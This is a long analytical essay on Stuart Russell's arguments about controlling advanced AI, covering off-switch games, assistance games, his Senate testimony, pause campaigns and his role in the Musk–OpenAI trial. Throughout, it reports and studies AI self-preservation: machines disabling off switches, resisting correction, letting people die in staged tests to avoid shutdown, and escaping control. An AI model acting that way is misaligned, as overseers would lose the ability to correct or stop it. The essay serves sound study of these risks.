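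Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, pressing the button raises the expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so the robot's best plan includes pressing it.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. This is a fair point about the example, because the robot should not press the button if it would lose more than 0.01 by doing so. He added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. The threat of retaliation also protects people less as machines improve, since a more capable machine can expect to resist them at less risk to itself.

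LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could correct the objective when problems appeared. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years before. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in finding a mistake and fixing it. He suggested they agreed that objectives must be updatable, because nobody can predict all the consequences of fixed incentives. They disagreed about the risk of someone accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could change.

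Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who also took part, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. That explains part of the disagreement, but LeCun's remedy also works only if the machine lets people update its objective, and a machine that is certain of its current objective has a reason to prevent that.

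LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. That was a good reason for calm then, but it is a much weaker one now. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) cites 2025 tests in which leading models acting as agents pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations had suggested.

One example in *Human Compatible* is a machine that suffocates humanity while removing acid from the oceans. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who criticised the book in the *New York Times*, thought that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense not to do this. Russell's answer to Rodney Brooks, that a machine can know people would object and still not care, also applies to Mitchell's criticism.

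### When a machine stops deferring

Critics who accept that machines might resist shutdown have asked whether uncertainty would prevent it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), written with support from MIRI, showed that a programming error can remove the robot's reason to obey. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then rates the risky action at 2 or 54, better than the safe action either way, so nothing the human does, including ordering it to shut down, can change its choice.

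The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other cases together contribute at most 1.45, so people would be better off without the robot. If engineers build in a shutdown command that the robot cannot override, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. However, the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can find a way to do so.

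*Human Compatible* contains the reply that the machine should give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. Carey's faulty robot gave the truth no probability at all, so no evidence could correct it. But Carey had already pointed out that no computer can reason over all possible values and all possible worlds. Engineers would have to use approximations, and each one might leave out something important. Carey's argument is stronger, at least until someone shows how to build a robot with such broad uncertainty. He thought it safer to rely on one small, carefully checked shutdown module than on the robot's entire model being right.

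A robot with no errors may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. Suppose that after years of watching people, the robot in the off-switch game raises its estimate of the probability that its action is good from 0.7 to 0.99. Acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot defers only if the human errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges a version of it. In the game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision, but a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

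One can reply that such a robot overrules people only when they are probably mistaken about what is good for them. Russell also thought that a machine might never become completely certain of human values, and that even a robot that knew them perfectly could lack some fact that the human has. These replies are reasonable if the robot's model is right. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and a robot that is confident because of such a mistake will not defer to them.

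### Whose preferences?

The original game has one human, and the paper that introduced it left groups of people with competing objectives for later work. Researchers now call games with several humans multi-principal assistance games. The obvious approach, adding up everyone's utility, requires a common scale. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Ann and −8 to Ben. The sum is +2, so the robot should go ahead. Doubling all Ben's numbers describes his choices equally well, but the sum becomes −6. The robot can't determine which scale is right by observing their behavior. Ann and Ben also each have a reason to exaggerate, which a single human with a helpful robot does not.

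Russell called conflicting preferences a problem for social scientists as well as engineers. He also worried about people who want to harm others, and suggested a version of Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. If everyone placed no value on other people's welfare, nobody would get much reward, so a machine might disregard such preferences. This could help with cruelty, but it would not help when decent people want different things.

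Assistance games also inherit the problem that people do not always choose well. The loser of a chess game did not mean to lose, and a robot that assumed she did would misunderstand her goals. Russell thought machines could learn from such behaviour only with much better models of how people think.

A deeper objection is that there may be no utility function to learn. Spizzirri, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin was right, no such function can represent human values completely. An assistance game lets the robot be unsure which utility function a person has, but assumes that she has one. Spizzirri still regards the games as an improvement on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, because they represent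 uncertainty explicitly.

Russell gave a partial answer in the exchange with LeCun, where he said that machines should be "minimally invasive" and leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear. A machine that cannot rank liberty against equality could then avoid trading one for the other and leave the choice to people. Spizzirri objects that asking people to decide every such case does not scale, which is a serious practical limit. But people already make such choices without a common measure, so Berlin's view doesn't show that a machine cannot help them.

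### A Minecraft assistant

For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of these games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Even so, experiments typically had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, built a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

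In their game, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

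Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with a simulated builder based partly on recordings of five people. They compared the assistant with one trained to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated builder |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, it built a wall too high, saw the person remove one block, and then removed the other extra blocks.

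Companies usually train chatbots differently. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, people compare its responses, and further training makes it produce the kind they prefer. This rewards the model for pleasing its raters, even by misleading them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so misleading them earns no reward. Because the assistant is also unsure of the goal and plans over many steps, it has a reason to ask questions.

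Laidlaw and colleagues have only outlined how to apply assistance games to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Scoring in the Minecraft experiment was exact, but the judge could make mistakes, and an assistant trained to satisfy it might learn to exploit them. The experiment measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off. It is good evidence that assistance games can work on large problems, but it provides little evidence about controlling a machine more capable than its users. Spizzirri writes that the industry has largely moved past assistance games.

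### Control or brakes

When the theory was new, Russell thought it was better to solve the control problem than to slow AI down. In February 2017 he said that the alternative, putting the brakes on AI or preventing some kinds of system altogether, "would be extremely difficult" given the money at stake. He wrote in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that nobody was then arguing for curbs on AI research, but that scientists could control research if necessary, as molecular biologists had shown at Asilomar in 1975 when they decided against genetically engineering humans.

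His preference depended on having enough time. He said in the same 2017 interview that if superintelligent systems were only five or six years away, the control problem would not be solved by then. In the *New York Times* in October 2019, Russell (2019) wrote that the work could take a decade, and that regulators would still have to ensure developers adopted safe systems and retired the rest. He added that if the work was not finished before machines overtook humans in the areas that matter, people might have to choose between curtailing AI research and risking the loss of control.

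## Demands on governments, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual radio series. His four lectures, "Living with Artificial Intelligence", covered superintelligent machines, autonomous weapons, jobs, and machines that are unsure what people want. He still presented the danger mainly as a problem that researchers could solve, but in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

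OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model then on the market, in March 2023. Within days the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training anything more powerful for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Russell was one of more than a thousand early signatories. In May he also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement but had not signed the letter, whose proposed pause would have delayed their next models.

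### The Senate testimony

On 25 July 2023 Russell appeared with Amodei and Yoshua Bengio before Senator Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee on technology and the law. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) he put the value of AGI at about $14 quadrillion. He imagined using it to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which would take roughly a tenfold rise in world output. He did not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. World output in the mid-2010s was about $76 trillion a year, so a tenfold rise adds roughly $700 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an extra income of that size for ever is worth

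700 / 0.05 = 14,000 trillion dollars

This assumes the money starts to flow at once. If it took twenty years to arrive, the figure would fall to about $5 quadrillion, still far more than companies invest. Russell called the prize a magnet whose pull grows as the field gets closer. In 2017 he had thought nobody could put the brakes on AI because so much money was at stake. Now he saw the money as a reason not to leave regulation to companies, and when a senator asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said no.

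His account of the danger had also changed. In his King Midas argument, engineers choose a machine's objective and get it wrong. A large language model instead learns to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell, win elections or find a spouse. Russell thought a model might pick up such goals too, and switch between them during a conversation. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had given it no such objective. Nobody can identify a model's goals from its billions of parameters, so nobody knows what to correct. The Bing conversation is weak evidence of a lasting goal, since a model that was only continuing a romantic script would produce much the same text. Russell said only that models may be forming objectives. The only obvious remedy he saw was to abandon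 language models as a route to general-purpose AI, which he did not expect companies to do.

Russell asked Congress to license AI companies and to register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs. He did not think this would be a great burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. He also wanted a federal agency with the power to make rules, because a statute could not keep up with the field. The European Union, for example, had drafted its AI Act before legislators were thinking about language models, and then had to add a section on them.

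The U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, records that Senator Josh Hawley ended by asking each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell chose the agency and a rule that systems must leave the market if they behave unacceptably. A company would have to recall a system that copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists build biological weapons or defamed a real person. Every system would also need a kill switch that worked on its copies. By December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he was calling these limits "red lines" and wanted developers to prove before release that their systems would not cross them. Governments already require such proof from the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines.

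Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a rule that would catch exactly the systems that threaten humanity. A machine could respect every red line and still be dangerous. He expected the rules to work mainly through incentives. If a company cannot sell a recalled system again until it has shown that the fault will never recur, it has to find out how the system works or build one it understands. He said that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, far more than any agency could spend on safety, and that the threat of a recall would push some of it towards safety.

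Russell's requirement was hard to meet, as the example of defamation shows. If a chatbot gives n independent answers and none is defamatory, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of defamation is below about 3/n. A million clean answers are therefore compatible with a rate of three per million, which would mean 3,000 defamatory answers a day for a service that gives a billion answers daily. Proof would require a mathematical understanding of language models that, by Russell's own account, nobody had. Strictly applied, the rule would have removed every chatbot from the market in 2023. He seems to have accepted this, writing "so be it" about the case in which a provider cannot show that its system is safe.

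Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute was asking Congress for the legal means to impose an immediate pause. Russell did not ask for this in his written testimony, but his recall rule could have stopped more than the letter would have, because it covered products already on sale.

### Objections to the pause

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" answered the March letter within days. They thought it fed AI hype by treating text generators as if they were beginning to have minds, and drew attention away from harm companies were already doing, for instance to badly paid workers and to people whose writing the companies took for training.

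The charge of hype does not fit Russell well. He told the Senate that language models were probably a piece of the AGI puzzle but were not AGI themselves, and that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce it. He compared their fluent output to a page from a book, which nobody considers intelligent. He also pointed out that they could not reliably add long numbers or make complex plans. Those examples are now dated and, if anything, look too cautious about what the models could do.

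Russell could point to his own proposals as evidence that he took present harms seriously. His testimony covers bias, manipulation, disinformation and unemployment before AGI, and it lists urgent regulation of current problems first. He and his critics agreed on some remedies, such as making companies open their systems to outside researchers. But legislatures have limited time, and such a broad list does not settle which problems they should address first.

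Others doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to do it without government intervention, which he thought would be terrible policy. Blumenthal, who was sympathetic to Russell, told the hearing that he did not think a pause would happen, because the industry was in a gold rush. Russell explained in the World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development* that the letter was meant to let slow-moving regulation catch up, not to ban AI research. To those who called AI impossible to regulate, he replied that governments had regulated nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI.

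Software is easy to copy and send abroad, and Russell conceded that policing its spread "seems to be essentially impossible". He looked to hardware instead, because very few companies can make advanced chips and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars. Computers now run any program that they do not recognise as malicious, but he wanted chips that would run only programs with evidence that they were safe. At first this evidence could be a digital signature from an authorised developer, and later a mathematical proof attached to the program, which the chip would check. The signature is feasible, since web browsers already rely on something similar. The proof would require somebody to define "safe" first, a difficulty Russell had already met in 2014.

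No laboratory paused. In September 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reported Stuart Russell's complaint that the technology industry had held off regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens".

### Races between companies and countries

Russell came to see the companies as stuck. In notes to an interview with him, The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from restraint. Suppose two companies can either race or wait, with these invented payoffs:

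| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If company B waits, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. If a government imposes a fine of 2 for racing, a company gets 2 by racing and 3 by waiting when the other waits, and −1 by racing and 0 by waiting when the other races. Waiting is then better in both cases. A company chief who wants to slow down can do little alone, which is why Russell took his demands to governments.

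Countries can be in the same position, and no one can fine them. Russell responded by starting with principles that rival states could accept. In October 2023 he, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang brought Western and Chinese scientists together in England for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing the following March, the participants agreed on their own red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. In July 2025, at China's main AI conference in Shanghai, Russell told Yicai Global that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" (*AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*). These meetings show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a text, though they cannot bind their governments to it.

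He also leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body of researchers that takes no corporate gifts and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. That September, he joined a call for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. In his contribution to the campaign's website, Red Lines, he reworked the line from his 2013 talk in Dulwich about the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last, this time asking world powers to make sure that it is not the last. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

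In October 2025 Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but the new prohibition would have no end date, and developers would have to make their case before it was lifted. Russell denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice, it would be a ban until someone could meet the requirement. Altman and Amodei were not among the 800 signatories, according to the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), in which Russell said that investors would not tolerate anyone who had second thoughts.

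### One in 100 million

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had deceived him about turning it into a business. His lawyers engaged Russell as an expert, and Russell testified under oath in a pretrial deposition on 2 December 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reproduces the exchange about extinction. A lawyer asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk. Russell answered with a limit that he thought people would accept, about 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the natural risk from asteroids. He said that leading experts and company chiefs were giving figures around 25 percent.

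An expert who gives 25 percent usually means a total over some years, so the two numbers need a common unit. If the risk is the same every year for ten years, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.25)<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percent, which is nearly three million times Russell's limit. Spread over a century, it would be about 0.29 percent a year, or 290,000 times the limit. In the interview about superintelligence he said that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

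The 25 percent is the weaker of the two numbers. Russell said he did not know where it came from, except that it was somebody's best guess. In the deposition he credited it to the economist Daron Acemoglu, but *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* attributes it to Amodei, so the name may be a mistake. When Amodei gave the figure publicly in September 2025, it was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers many outcomes besides extinction. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who also signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the risk was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

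However, the argument can hold even if the guesses are very bad. If the experts have overstated the risk a thousandfold, it is still about 2,500 times too high. To meet Russell's limit over ten years, the total risk would have to be below 1 in 10 million, and someone who can only guess at the risk cannot promise that. As in his Senate testimony, ignorance about the risk counts against the developer, who has to show that the risk is small.

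His limit is also open to question. People put up with the risk from asteroids because they have had no choice, and they accept much larger risks for things they want. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction averages 80 deaths a year. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, and people still accept cars. So strict a limit makes sense only if extinction is far worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it also prevents all future generations. Many people believe that, but Russell would need to argue for it. His argument would still work with a looser limit, because a yearly extinction risk of 2.8 percent is nearly 200 times the risk of dying on the roads, which is roughly 1 in 7,000 a year.

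The calculation should also include the lives AI could save and the protection it might give humanity against other disasters. These benefits would have to be enormous to offset a risk anywhere near the experts' figures, and a safer AI developed later could deliver most of them too. Averaging the risk over ten years also hides which systems it comes from. If nearly all of it comes from machines much more capable than today's, the argument supports banning their development more clearly than it supports withdrawing the chatbots now on sale.

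Russell told the lawyers that there was at least qualitative evidence, since existing systems had been willing to let people die to avoid being switched off. PC Gamer suggests he may have meant Anthropic experiments in which researchers staged emergencies that set a model's survival against a person's. The experiments show that models can behave this way, but give little indication of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

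OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell, describing him as a "prominent AI doomer" whose views were speculative and alarmist. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* pointed out that Altman had signed the same warning about extinction as Russell. Altman's signature is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not make extinction relevant to a dispute about a company's structure. The judge kept extinction scenarios out of the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She replied "I believe you may believe that" when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo insisted that the risks were real.

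Russell testified at the OpenAI trial on 4 May 2026 as the only AI expert called by Musk's side. *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* describes his job as giving background and establishing that the technology was dangerous enough to worry about. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) found his warning clear but noted that he had not answered the central legal question. He could hardly have answered it, because a computer scientist can explain why a promise to put safety first would matter but has no special knowledge of what Altman promised Musk. Musk was also not an ideal plaintiff for Russell's cause, since his own company, xAI, was trying to build AGI.

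### Calling for the brakes

By 2026 Russell was asking governments directly to restrain AI development, something he had thought extremely difficult in 2017. During an AI summit in New Delhi in February, he told the news agency AFP that technology chiefs understood the dangers but were caught in an arms race, and that governments should pull the brakes (NDTV, *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*). At another event in the city, he urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm and said it might take a Chernobyl-scale disaster before they regulated AI (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). A week later in Paris, he told his association's second conference that AI systems' behaviour in tests was producing "flashing warning signals". His examples included agents that escaped human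 control or plotted to (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026).

The Information, a technology publication, ran an interview with Russell in October under the headline "Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible". The headline is hedged and is not evidence that he has given up on assistance games. He had never told governments that the games were ready. In his 2023 testimony, he called them a general framework for provably beneficial AI but said the technology was far from developed enough for regulators to require it.

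In November Russell returned to New Delhi and warned again about AI that imitates people. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reported his argument that AI systems learn from data that humans produce, so they could also learn self-preservation and take "pre-emptive" action against people. They would have a reason to do so if they faced a general threat, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). In his 2019 example, a robot sent to fetch coffee resisted being switched off only because it could not fetch the coffee otherwise. A model that has absorbed the human wish to live would have a reason to resist even without a task. This also weakens Yann LeCun's old objection that AI never evolved and so has no survival instinct, because the people whose writing it imitates did evolve. Later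 that month, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) covered his question of who stays in control as AI agents gain autonomy.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to transform society, but they would focus on reforming institutions. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

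Hospitals, courts and most workplaces will probably take years to reorganise around any new technology. Resilience is also a sensible answer to fraud, cyberattacks and epidemics, from which a well-prepared society can recover. But Russell is worried about a machine that people cannot stop, which would not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Slow adoption would protect people only if the machine could do little harm without human help. In 2023 Russell told the Senate that AI systems could already send email, order custom DNA online and hire people to carry out any task, so a machine with money could buy much of the help it needed.
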